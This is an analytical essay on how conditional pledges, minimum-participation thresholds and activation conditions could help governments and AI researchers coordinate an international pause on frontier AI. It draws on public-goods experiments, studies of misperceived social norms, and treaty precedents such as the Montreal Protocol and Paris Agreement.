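In half the sessions every contribution was useful, so the group did best if all six joined. When all players had the same payoffs, each earned 27 with a full agreement and 10 with none. Groups set the minimum at six in 72 percent of rounds, and in 95 percent of those rounds all six joined. Overall, these groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum possible. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with 22 to about 61 percent in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum.

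In the other sessions, contributions beyond the third added no benefit, so the efficient agreement had three members and three free riders. With equal payoffs, the members earned 13.5 each and the free riders 23.5. A selfish player whose signature would complete the agreement should have joined, because joining earned 13.5 and refusing earned 10. But the agreement formed less than half the time when groups set the minimum at three. In 18 of the 31 rounds where it failed, the player who blocked it had voted for that minimum.

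McEvoy and colleagues explain this by inequality aversion, a dislike of having less than others. Someone with this preference may hope that three other people will form the agreement, but would rather have no agreement than be one of the three who pay. Groups also set the minimum at six in about a quarter of these rounds, which prevented free-riding but meant that half of the contributions would be wasted. Players still blocked profitable agreements in a later version that reshuffled the groups between rounds, so they were not simply trying to look tough to the same partners.

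Governments may resent rivals who profit from their restraint even more than the students did. A prime minister would find it hard to defend a deal like the five-state pause with a threshold of three, which gives outsiders nine times as much as signatories. In the experiment, the minimum worked best when it required everyone to join, and a pause among the few states that can train frontier models could set the same requirement.

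The chance to free ride can also affect the order in which players decide. McEvoy found in *Not It* that people hurried to opt out of a coalition when being outside it paid more. An early, public refusal leaves the remaining players to supply the members the coalition needs.

### When each player names a number

A pledge can let each person choose their own threshold. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, ran the first experiment on such a rule. He put 195 people into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round every player had 10 points, and each contribution of 10 points gave 6 points to every member. In the comparison groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the other groups, each player could commit to contribute, not to contribute, or to contribute only if at least one, two, three or four others did. A computer then found the largest set of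 contributors whose conditions were all satisfied.

Suppose three of five players will each contribute if at least two others do, and the remaining two refuse. The three contribute, because each one's condition is met. If they had each required three others, nobody would have contributed.

The two rules produced similar contributions in the early rounds and then diverged. Over the second half of the game, players contributed 93 percent of the time under the conditional rule and 60 percent under the ordinary one. Reischmann also ran a harder version in which each player had a 20 percent chance of getting no benefit from the project, and only that player knew whether they would benefit. Among those who benefited, the rates were 81 and 53 percent. But in this version, cooperation under the conditional rule dropped sharply at the end, when some players tried to free ride and their groups' arrangements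 collapsed.

The payoffs were the same under both rules, so the conditional offers changed what people did rather than merely publicizing contributions they would have made anyway. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proved that a group can settle only where no change would help one member without hurting another, if players keep switching to offers that are at least as good for them and that can't leave them contributing in a worse outcome. Only about half of the offers in Reischmann's experiment met both conditions.

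Such a resting point isn't always a full agreement. In Reischmann's game, an outsider to a three-person agreement earns 28, compared with 30 if all five contribute, so both outsiders can safely offer to join if everyone else does. In the five-state pause, an outsider to a three-state agreement gets 9, compared with 7 if all five pause. It has no reason to make that offer, and the pause could stay at three states. Letting governments name their own conditions would help them find an agreement they all want, but it wouldn't persuade a state to join if it does better by staying out.

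### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Negotiators set the number of signatures that activates a pledge, so it is known, but the amount of computation at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game once in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

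With a known threshold, the students faced a coordination problem much like the one in a unanimous assurance contract. An equal share was 15 chips, five of which cost €1 each. A student who withheld those five would save €5 but cause a loss of €15. In another set of games, the threshold was still 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Across both sets, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe.

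The experimenters then made the threshold uncertain, equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.20 to the student who buys the chip and €2 to the group, so a selfish student won't pay €1 for it. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided catastrophe. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold.

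The students with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than those with a known threshold, but about four in five then contributed less than they had pledged. With a known threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. This is fairly good evidence that non-binding promises are much more reliable when the people making them have a selfish reason to keep them. The results also suggest that one defector can make a group fail. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one student broke a pledge by a wide margin. Even if each of ten parties is 99 percent reliable, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one will break its word.

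Later work suggests that uncertainty about the threshold would have to be quite small for cooperation to succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation succeeded when this uncertainty was below a certain level and collapsed when it was above it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* puts that level between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value, and adds that an early warning does not guarantee that a group will stop in time.

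Thresholds for AI are nowhere near that precise. The compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected span a ten-thousandfold range, partly because nobody knows where the danger begins. Governments could agree that a catastrophe is possible and sign a cap, yet each could still believe that one more training run would probably be safe. The conditional pledge would then solve the problem of who goes first but give no one a strong reason to comply, so inspections or penalties would have to supply one.

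### "I will if you will"

Climate negotiators have mostly asked each country to choose its own target or bargained over a different target for each. In 2015 MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft proposed a common commitment instead, with the slogan "I will if you will", in which countries would negotiate a single carbon price for all of them. One price is easier to agree on than a long list of targets, and it makes the commitment reciprocal, because a country that asks more of the others must also do more itself.

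*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested the idea on 500 people in Munich. (Ockenfels also co-wrote the proposal.) The subjects played in groups of four. In the main version, they had different endowments and benefited differently from a common project. They first chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined had three minutes to make proposals under one of three rules. Under the first, each participant could commit to their own contribution. Under the second, they could try to agree unanimously on a tailored contribution for each participant. Under the third, they could each propose a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound all the participants.

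Binding everyone to the lowest proposal gives participants a reason to propose larger contributions. A proposal affects the outcome only if it is the lowest, and raising it then raises everyone's contribution. Nobody has to contribute more than they proposed. In a negotiation over AI, governments could each propose a compute cap and accept the loosest one. If the proposals were 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the cap would be 10²⁶, and the government that proposed it could tighten the limit on its rivals only by tightening its own.

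The table shows how many people joined the negotiation and how much the whole group invested, as a percentage of the best possible amount. The first three columns are for unequal players.

| What players negotiated | Joined, agreement enforced | Invested, agreement enforced | Invested, not enforced | Invested by equal players, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own contribution | 83% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
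| A tailored contribution for each player | 88% | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| One minimum for everyone | 82% | 83% | 52% | 57% |

Tailored agreements worked well when players reached them, but 57 percent of the negotiations over them failed because everyone preferred a deal in which someone else did more. When the players were equal, an equal split was the obvious tailored agreement, and a single minimum no longer did better than tailored bargaining. A single minimum therefore seems to help most when the players differ and have no obvious way to divide the burden, as would be the case with the United States, China and Britain.

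Its weakness is that one reluctant participant sets the level for all. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that among 192 countries some will always oppose an ambitious policy, and suggest starting with a club of the main players. An AI pause could start with fewer countries than a climate agreement, but it can't exclude a leading developer just for proposing a very loose cap.

### Unequal governments and no outside enforcer

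The unenforced games most closely resemble the position of governments. Players could break an agreement without penalty, so selfish players should have invested nothing under any rule. Under the single minimum, players promised 78 percent of the best amount and invested 52 percent. That 52 percent was more than players invested under either of the other rules with full enforcement. A good negotiating rule can therefore matter as much as enforcement, at least among people who feel some duty to keep a promise.

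Governments have one advantage over these players, who were anonymous and changed partners every round. If a state broke a pause, the same rivals could retaliate later. But the laboratory computer recorded every contribution correctly, while a government might hide a training run, and the threat of retaliation would not deter a state that expected to escape detection.

The inequality in the Munich game was also mild. If all four players invested 75, which gave the best possible total, even those who benefited least would gain 45. The experiment therefore shows how unequal players might divide a gain they all share, but not what happens when a leading state would lose from a joint pause, as the two leaders do in the unequal version of the five-state example. A uniform cap also requires very different sacrifices, since a limit of 10²⁶ operations could halt a leading company's next model while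 barely affecting a country with no such company.

Leaders might encourage others to cooperate by moving early. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, early and unconditional cooperation by high-emission players was important for sharing out the reductions efficiently. But both high- and low-emission players tended to take advantage of the other group's concessions by demanding to keep more of their own emissions. A unilateral American or Chinese offer to slow down AI development could start a negotiation but also weaken the other side's reason to make concessions. A conditional offer reduces this risk because it gives the other side nothing until it reciprocates.

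The largest difference between these experiments and an AI pause is how much a defector can gain. Schmidt and Ockenfels's subjects earned about €20 for a session, and someone who broke an agreement gained a little money before the next round began on the same terms. A state that broke a pause might gain a lead that left its rivals unable to respond. Reischmann's groups also needed several rounds of real successes and failures before the conditional rule outperformed the ordinary one. Governments could revise their published conditions many times before a pledge took effect, but they might not get a second chance after a pause failed.

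## Whether conditional pledges reveal hidden support

Governments that want an AI pause may keep quiet because each believes the others don't want one. This mistake can last for years, because people who think they are in a minority hide their views, and their silence misleads everyone who agrees with them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real view under social pressure. Psychologists use "pluralistic ignorance" for a situation in which most people privately hold an opinion but think most others hold the opposite one. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) mentions two historical cases. Many people in the late Soviet Union opposed the regime but thought others supported it, and in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

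### A cascade among six governments

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how this kind of silence ends or persists. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose six governments would each call publicly for an AI pause once enough others had done so. The table shows how many others each government needs, in two cases that differ only in government B's threshold.

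| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

In the first case, government A speaks up without waiting for anyone. B follows, C and D join once two have spoken, E joins once four have, and F joins once five have. In the second case, A speaks up and nobody follows, because B now wants two others to go first. An observer would count six supporters in the first case and one in the second, although the governments want almost the same things in both cases.

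A conditional pledge avoids this problem because nobody has to go public before the others. The six could sign a call for a pause that they will publish only once all six have signed. Each would then have five co-signers, as many as even F needs, so all six can sign in the second case too. None of them has changed its mind, but the pledge publicizes what they were already willing to do and leads them to do it.

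Calling for a pause is easier than pausing, however, and governments again have a reason to free ride once they have to stop their own companies. If a pause can begin without a particular state, that state has more reason to stay out when it learns that all its rivals secretly favour a pause. Revealing support is therefore more useful when the pledge takes effect only if every important state joins.

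Private reassurance may also fail where a public announcement would work. Suppose Washington and Beijing will each pause only if sure that the other will. An envoy tells each separately that the other is willing. Washington still doesn't know whether Beijing has received the same assurance. Without it Beijing would not pause, so Washington doesn't either. A joint announcement removes this doubt because each side sees the other hear it. Their willingness becomes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate by creating this kind of knowledge.

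### Evidence that people misjudge support

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether correcting people's beliefs about others changes behaviour. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-seven percent said yes, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though accurate guesses earned them money.

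The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. Each man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who were not told, 23 percent chose the app. Being told the number raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. The study was too small to tell whether informing the men led more wives to find work.

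The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers ran a national survey in which some men reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one man thought about women working. This method put support at 80 percent, close to the 82 percent found by asking directly. Researchers could use the same method to measure support for a pause among AI company employees who fear their employers' reaction.

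Studies of climate change have found similar mistakes but smaller effects on behaviour. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, found that 79 percent of Americans thought people in the country should try to fight global warming, but respondents guessed 61 percent on average. They also asked people to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out some of the choices, picked at random. People who were told the true figure gave $16 more than those who were not, an increase of about 6 percent.

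That project led to a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. People whose guess was 10 percentage points higher were about 4.6 points more likely to be willing to give. This fits conditional cooperation, although people may also assume that others think as they do.

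People who work on policy make the same mistake. Oxford researchers asked 191 attendees of the United Nations Environment Assembly, including at least 24 active negotiators, to estimate the worldwide figure. Their estimate was 37 percent, while the actual figure was 69 percent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* (2025). A government that misjudged its voters this badly on AI might reject a pause that most of them wanted.

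Two newer studies suggest that correcting the error often changes little. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. In one survey, 37 percent said they would donate 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 percent did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed that 23 percent had donated, so the true figure would have disappointed them. In other surveys, people who heard that 68 percent of others were willing to donate became more willing themselves, with no obvious effect on actual donations. University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reports on a German study of 2,801 people. Those who learned about public support for climate action still remembered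 it two weeks later, but their own policy preferences and plans didn't change.

The difference probably lies in what was holding people back. Most of the men in Riyadh already approved of women working but feared their neighbours' disapproval, and learning how many others approved could relieve that fear. Giving to charity costs money even if everybody approves. An AI researcher who is afraid to speak up is more like the men in Riyadh, while a government that has to halt its own industry is more like the donors. Revealing hidden support for a pause may therefore get more people to speak in favour of one without getting many governments to stop.

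No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers or officials both whether they favour a pause and how many of their peers do. The closest equivalent is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), in which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 researchers who work on language and AI whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and how many of their peers would. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field. This suggests AI researchers can badly misjudge each other's views, but the survey didn't cover a pause, and opinions may have changed a great deal since 2022.

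*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report private alarm inside the companies. These accounts show that some employees are afraid, but not how many, and people who are afraid of a model may still oppose a pause. In an online discussion, *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one participant defended a colleague's right to speak out about the race to superintelligence but rejected a ban or pause.

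### Secret names and public names

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would let researchers reveal their willingness to stop without exposing themselves. Each signer would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests covering seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signers could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research.

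A website would check where each signer worked and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish a count for each lab without naming the lab. In the proposal's example, three labs have counts of 27, 98 and 125. If N were 100, the first would need 73 more signatures, the second would need two, and the third would already have enough. Signers could see how close the walkout was and prepare for it.

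Secrecy matters to these signers because some could lose their right to stay in the country along with their jobs. But somebody has to hold the list, and by the proposal's own account there may be no risk-free way to check a work email address. The organizers could encrypt the names and split the key among several institutions, so that no single one could read them. That would protect the stored list, but signers could still be exposed when they prove where they work. The names also become public when the walkout begins, so N has to be large enough that a company would hesitate to fire everyone on the list. Because every lab must reach N, employees at the least willing lab can block the whole walkout. That may well be a Chinese lab, where signers could face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

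*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the best-known statement by AI employees, listed its signatories publicly and set no condition for signing. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It came out on 28 July and soon had more than 1,200 signatures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

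The statement revealed much less about support for a pause, since signers promised nothing and many of them don't want one, according to a policy expert quoted by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and OpenAI's said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some employees may have signed to please their bosses, which would be preference falsification in favour of restraint.

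A third campaign, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, keeps names private but publishes the number of pledges. Its page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The organizers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. By 31 May 2026 the page had 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the target. MIRI, the research institute behind the campaign, was still inviting pledges in August.

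### How much a signature reveals

A government that opposes a pause might sign a conditional pledge for the good publicity. Suppose that publicity is worth r to the government, and it would lose L from a pause. If signing raises the chance of a pause by p, the government gains r and loses p × L on average, so it signs whenever p is less than r/L. With r = 1 and L = 10, it signs if signing would raise the chance of a pause by less than 10 percentage points.

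Suppose a pledge needs all five states to sign, and this government thinks the other four will decide independently. If each is 50 percent likely to sign, there is about a 6 percent chance that all four will, so the government signs for the praise. At 60 percent each, the chance rises to about 13 percent and the government refuses.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of support when the threshold looks out of reach. Suppose that 40 percent of governments sincerely want a pause and always sign. If nobody expects the pledge to activate, the other 60 percent sign too, so an observer who sees a government sign should still put the chance that it is sincere at 40 percent. If activation looks likely enough, the insincere governments refuse, and a signature raises the estimate to 100 percent. The problem is worse if signing takes some effort, because sincere governments may not bother with a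 hopeless pledge, and most of the signatures could then come from governments that only wanted praise.

This calculation assumes that a pause hurts the insincere government whether or not it has signed. If the harm comes from its own obligation to stop, the government has to consider the whole chance that the pledge will activate, not just the increase from its signature. These two probabilities are the same when everyone has to sign, but they can differ greatly under a lower threshold. A government that is almost certain the pause will begin without it might sign for the praise if the pause hurts it either way, but would stay out if the harm comes from its own obligation. L is also smaller if a signatory can easily break its promise. With L = 2, the government in the example would sign even if that raised the chance of a pause by 49 percentage points.

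Keeping names secret makes a signature more informative because it reduces r, since nobody can praise researchers for joining a walkout list that is hidden. If the condition is met, signers get credit, but they then have to leave their work or publicly break their word. The march pledge also brings little praise, but the total is so far below 100,000 that someone who signs casually runs almost no risk of having to travel to Washington. *Conditional kickstarter for the Don't Build It march*, by the page's designer, predicts that many signers will mean only that they would make a good-faith effort to attend.

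### Whether governments could sign in secret

A reporter publicly asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a coordinated slowdown, and its vague answer could have concealed either willingness or refusal. A private question might get a clearer reply. Governments can't keep a treaty secret through ratification, which usually requires a legislative vote. But before formal talks, leaders could tell a trusted intermediary whether they would accept a particular text. Britain has offered to be an "honest broker" on AI standards, although Beijing might not trust such a close American ally in this role.

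If the pledge depends on the United States and China, the intermediary should announce only whether both have said yes. Suppose the United States says yes and China says no, and the intermediary announces that there is no deal. The United States can work out that China refused, but China can't tell how the United States answered, because it would have heard the same announcement either way. It therefore learns nothing it could use to demand concessions. If the intermediary instead announced that one of the two had agreed, China would know it was the United States.

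Beijing could still say yes insincerely to find out whether Washington was willing. The intermediary could discourage this by immediately publishing any text that both sides had accepted, so that a government testing its rival would risk committing itself publicly. Even so, secrecy has drawbacks for governments that it doesn't have for researchers. A secret offer can't win over voters or encourage other countries to join, and a new leader can abandon it without embarrassment. Intelligence agencies may also discover it, and a leak would expose the government to the pressure it was trying to avoid.

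### What a failed public pledge reveals

If a public pledge fails, observers may conclude that few people support its aim. They can be badly wrong, as in the second case of the six governments, where an observer sees only one supporter even though all six would speak up together. The organizers of the Washington march chose a high threshold partly because a small march can send the wrong message, yet their page publicly shows how far they are from reaching it.

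Some people who want the march to succeed have other reasons not to pledge. In the discussion under *Conditional kickstarter for the Don't Build It march*, several objected to the campaign's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. One found it hard to commit to an unknown date, and others wanted a different city or a first target of 10,000. The page also had considerably more requests for notifications (1,896) than pledges.

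According to the walkout proposal, there would be some benefit even if its condition were never met, because failure would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so strengthen the case for government regulation. But opponents of regulation could interpret the same failure as evidence that the people who know the technology best aren't very worried. Neither interpretation accounts for researchers who would have signed if they had expected enough others to sign.

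Among governments, a public failure could make the next attempt harder. If the United States and China openly declined to sign, smaller countries that were quietly willing would have less reason to speak up. Organizers can reduce this risk by asking potential signatories in private first, as the walkout proposal would do with a survey, and by publishing nothing until they reach the threshold. But a hidden count can't attract more signatures as it grows. The march page's designer, for example, wanted to pass 1,000 pledges because people might then believe that the march could happen.

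## Choosing the condition that activates the pause

Governments drafting a pause have to decide what to count as well as how much of it to require, because one state's signature can matter far more than another's. The organizers of the Washington march only had to decide how many people to wait for. An activation condition can require a minimum number of states, a minimum share of something such as AI compute, the participation of particular states, or a combination of these.

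### Four kinds of condition

The treaty that created the International Criminal Court needed a simple count of 60 ratifications, out of 139 signatories, to take effect (Kohnz 2006, *Ratification quotas in international agreements*). It took effect in 2002, and neither the United States nor China has ever ratified it. A court can operate without those two countries, but an AI pause without them would achieve little.

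The international whaling convention could take effect only after six of its fourteen signatories had ratified it, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country on such a list can block the agreement by not ratifying it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 listed states, has never taken effect.

A share condition gives larger players more weight, as in the compact among American states that will take effect once its members hold 270 electoral votes. Environmental treaties have often combined a share with a count. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The share kept a group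 of small consumers from activating the treaty alone, and the count prevented a few large consumers from doing so. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the article allowed.

The negotiators also had to decide how to count the European Community. They agreed that a regional organization's ratification would not count in addition to those of its member states. A pause would need a similar rule, since the European Union could otherwise count as one party, twenty-seven, or twenty-eight.

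The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after ratification by 55 parties that produced at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. That condition was met on 5 October 2016, and the agreement took effect thirty days later, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. The United States and China together produced almost 40 percent of emissions, according to Wikipedia's *Paris Agreement*. Without either country, the agreement could have taken effect only if countries producing about nine-tenths of the remaining emissions had joined.

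### Applying the formulas to AI compute

AI compute is much more concentrated than emissions. In early 2025 Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States hosted about 75 percent of their combined performance, China about 15 percent, and all other countries about 10 percent. These shares are only a rough guide, because the dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

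On those figures, countries other than the United States together have 25 percent of the compute, and countries other than China have 85 percent. The table applies these shares to several possible conditions.

| Condition | Could others meet it without the United States? | Could others meet it without China? |
|---|---|---|
| Any ten states | Yes | Yes |
| States with 55 percent of AI compute | No | Yes |
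| Eleven states with two-thirds of AI compute | No | Yes |
| States with 90 percent of AI compute | No | No |
| The United States, China and any eight others | No | No |

The Montreal and Paris percentages would therefore be a poor condition for a pause. The United States could meet either share alone, and a few allies could make up the required number of countries. The United States would then have to stop while China continued, which is what American opponents of a pause say they fear. Only a threshold above 85 percent would require China to join, and setting one that high would amount to requiring the United States and China by name.

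The drafters' choice of measure also affects which parties are essential. If they used the production of AI chips, the essential party would be Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them. Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips. But most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, and it usually can't ratify United Nations treaties. A condition based on chip production might be impossible to meet unless the text let Taiwan take part in some other way. There is a precedent in nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

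### Why stable agreements tend to be small or shallow

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994) asked what countries could achieve under that constraint in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Economists in this field call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

The five-state example shows how this limits an agreement. When a state pauses, every state gains 3 and the pausing state gives up 8. Suppose the members of an agreement do whatever is best for them as a group, and the agreement has no minimum number of members.

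Two members would not pause, because each pause would be worth only 6 to the pair and would cost 8. Three members would pause, because each pause would then be worth 9 to the group, and each member would get 1. If one of the three left, the other two would go back to racing and it would get 0, so all three stay. With four members, each gets 4, but a member that left would get 9 because the remaining three would keep pausing. With all five, each gets 7 and could get 12 by leaving. The only stable pause therefore has three members. Neither outsider wants to join, since joining would reduce its payoff from 9 to 4.

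The stable number of members stays at three however many states there are. Three members achieve 60 percent of the possible gain in a world of five such states, but only 15 percent in a world of twenty. Barrett found a similar pattern in two more elaborate models. When many countries share a resource, an agreement can do little to improve on what the countries would do without it. This pattern is more encouraging for AI than for the climate, because very few states can train frontier models.

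States could instead make a treaty so undemanding that everybody joins. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes this as a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Penalties can keep members in, but a stricter treaty needs more severe penalties because it offers a larger reward for staying out. A severe penalty usually hurts the countries that impose it, so a free rider may not believe the threat.

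Suppose the five states could credibly threaten any state that stays out with a loss of 2. A state gains 5 by staying out of a full pause, so the threat is too small. It would be just large enough for a treaty 40 percent as strict, with benefits and costs reduced in proportion. All five would join and gain 14 in total, less than the 21 they gain when only three pause fully. If the threatened loss were 4, the treaty could be 80 percent as strict, and the five would gain 28. A loose cap that every AI power accepts is therefore not always better than a strict one that some don't join.

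Barrett discusses a more optimistic theory, in which patient countries that deal with each other indefinitely can sustain any mutually beneficial agreement by punishing whoever breaks it. But Barrett notes that this result no longer holds in general for three or more players once they can renegotiate. After one of five states breaks a pause, for example, the other four would lose 4 each by resuming the race to punish it, so they may prefer to forgive. The result can still hold for two players. If only the United States and China could build frontier models, either would have its own reason to resume training as soon as the other did.

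### Why states would agree to a minimum

A minimum participation rule is supposed to reduce the incentive to free ride by making one state's refusal cancel the pause. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. In the model, countries adopt a minimum even though a state that hopes to free ride might be expected to oppose one, and the minimum sustains an agreement that some but not all of them join.

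Without such a rule, three of the five states pause and two stay out, so a state that doesn't know which role it will have can expect 4.2 on average. With a minimum of four participants the average is 5.6, and with a minimum of five every state gets 7. If the states choose the rule before anyone knows who would stay out, all five should vote to require unanimity.

A state that is sure it can stay out will instead vote for a minimum of four, because it gets 12 when four others pause and only 9 when three do. This may help explain why, as Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) observed in the earlier version, countries often agree to a minimum even when some of them do not intend to sign. In negotiations over a pause, a government's support for a demanding condition would therefore not prove that it planned to take part.

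Hans-Peter Weikard, Leo Wangler and Andreas Freytag have extended this theory to unequal countries, allowing the minimum to be set by membership or by contributions. The distinction matters in the unequal version of the five-state example. Each of the two leaders provides a benefit of 6 by pausing, while each of the three smaller states provides 1 and gives up 2. If the condition is any three states, the smaller ones can activate the pause without the leaders. Each smaller state then gains 1, and each leader gains 3 without pausing.

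If the condition instead requires the participating states to provide at least 12 of the possible 15 units of safety, it can't be met without both leaders. Weighting the condition this way prevents a nearly useless pause, but the leaders would still refuse to join unless the small states compensated them.

### Whether the others would go ahead anyway

A threshold of five works only if four signatories would go back to racing when the fifth state refuses, even though each would gain 4 by pausing without it. They are free to sign a new text with a threshold of four. If the fifth state expects them to do so, it will stay out and collect 12 instead of 7.

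The main objection to using a minimum to prevent free riding is that countries may not carry out the threat to do nothing below it. According to *International Climate Change Agreements*, a chapter section by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, the threat is not credible in the vast majority of cases. The panel adds that treaties usually end up with more parties than the minimum, so most of those parties could have stayed out without stopping the treaty from taking effect. It concludes that the minimum may do more to coordinate countries than to give them a reason to join.

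The Paris Agreement fits this description, since it needed 55 parties to take effect and now has 194. But each party chooses its own emissions target, so joining requires little sacrifice and there is less reason to free ride. With membership so far above 55, the threshold isn't what keeps most parties in. This doesn't show what would happen under a treaty that required a large sacrifice from a few states.

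Economists who think a minimum can support large agreements often assume that countries won't form a smaller agreement if they miss it. In *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), an agreement to cut pollution is void if too few countries ratify it, and the model does not let those that did ratify make a smaller one among themselves. Under these rules, a wide range of agreements can take effect, including one that every country joins.

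Kohnz replies that any smaller agreement would be a poor substitute, because stable coalitions are very small. This gives a state some reason not to refuse. The four remaining states in the example also have an incentive to leave, so new talks might end with only three states pausing. The state that refused would then get 9 if it stayed outside and 1 if it became one of the three. It gains from refusing only if it is more than 75 percent sure of staying outside. A government known for caution might not be that sure, but one that had publicly sworn never to pause might be.

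### What could make the threshold believable

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold so that if one state dropped out, the others would not want to keep pausing. In the five-state example, a threshold of three does this, because two states pausing alone would be worse off than in the race.

Ruritania's condition is believable where it requires the United States and China to ratify, but doubtful where it requires eight other countries. If China refused, the United States would give up its lead to its closest rival by pausing, so Beijing could reasonably expect Washington to keep training. Washington could likewise expect Beijing to keep training if the United States refused. If both of them and seven other countries had ratified, though, they probably wouldn't abandon the pause because an eighth was missing. Requiring eight others could make the pause look less like a private deal between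 two powers, but it would give any one of them little reason to sign.

A penalty on outsiders lets a pause start at a believable threshold and then grow. Suppose the threshold is three and each outsider loses 6 once the pause begins. With three states pausing, a fourth gets 4 by joining and 3 by staying out. The fifth then gets 7 by joining and 6 by staying out. All five states join, although the condition required only three.

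Such penalties helped the Montreal Protocol gain members. Its parties threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and they paid developing countries' costs of complying. Barrett thinks the trade threat was believable mainly because production of the banned chemicals would otherwise have moved to non-members (leakage), which gave parties their own reasons to impose the restrictions. The threat also did little economic harm, because a threat that persuades every country to join never has to be carried out.

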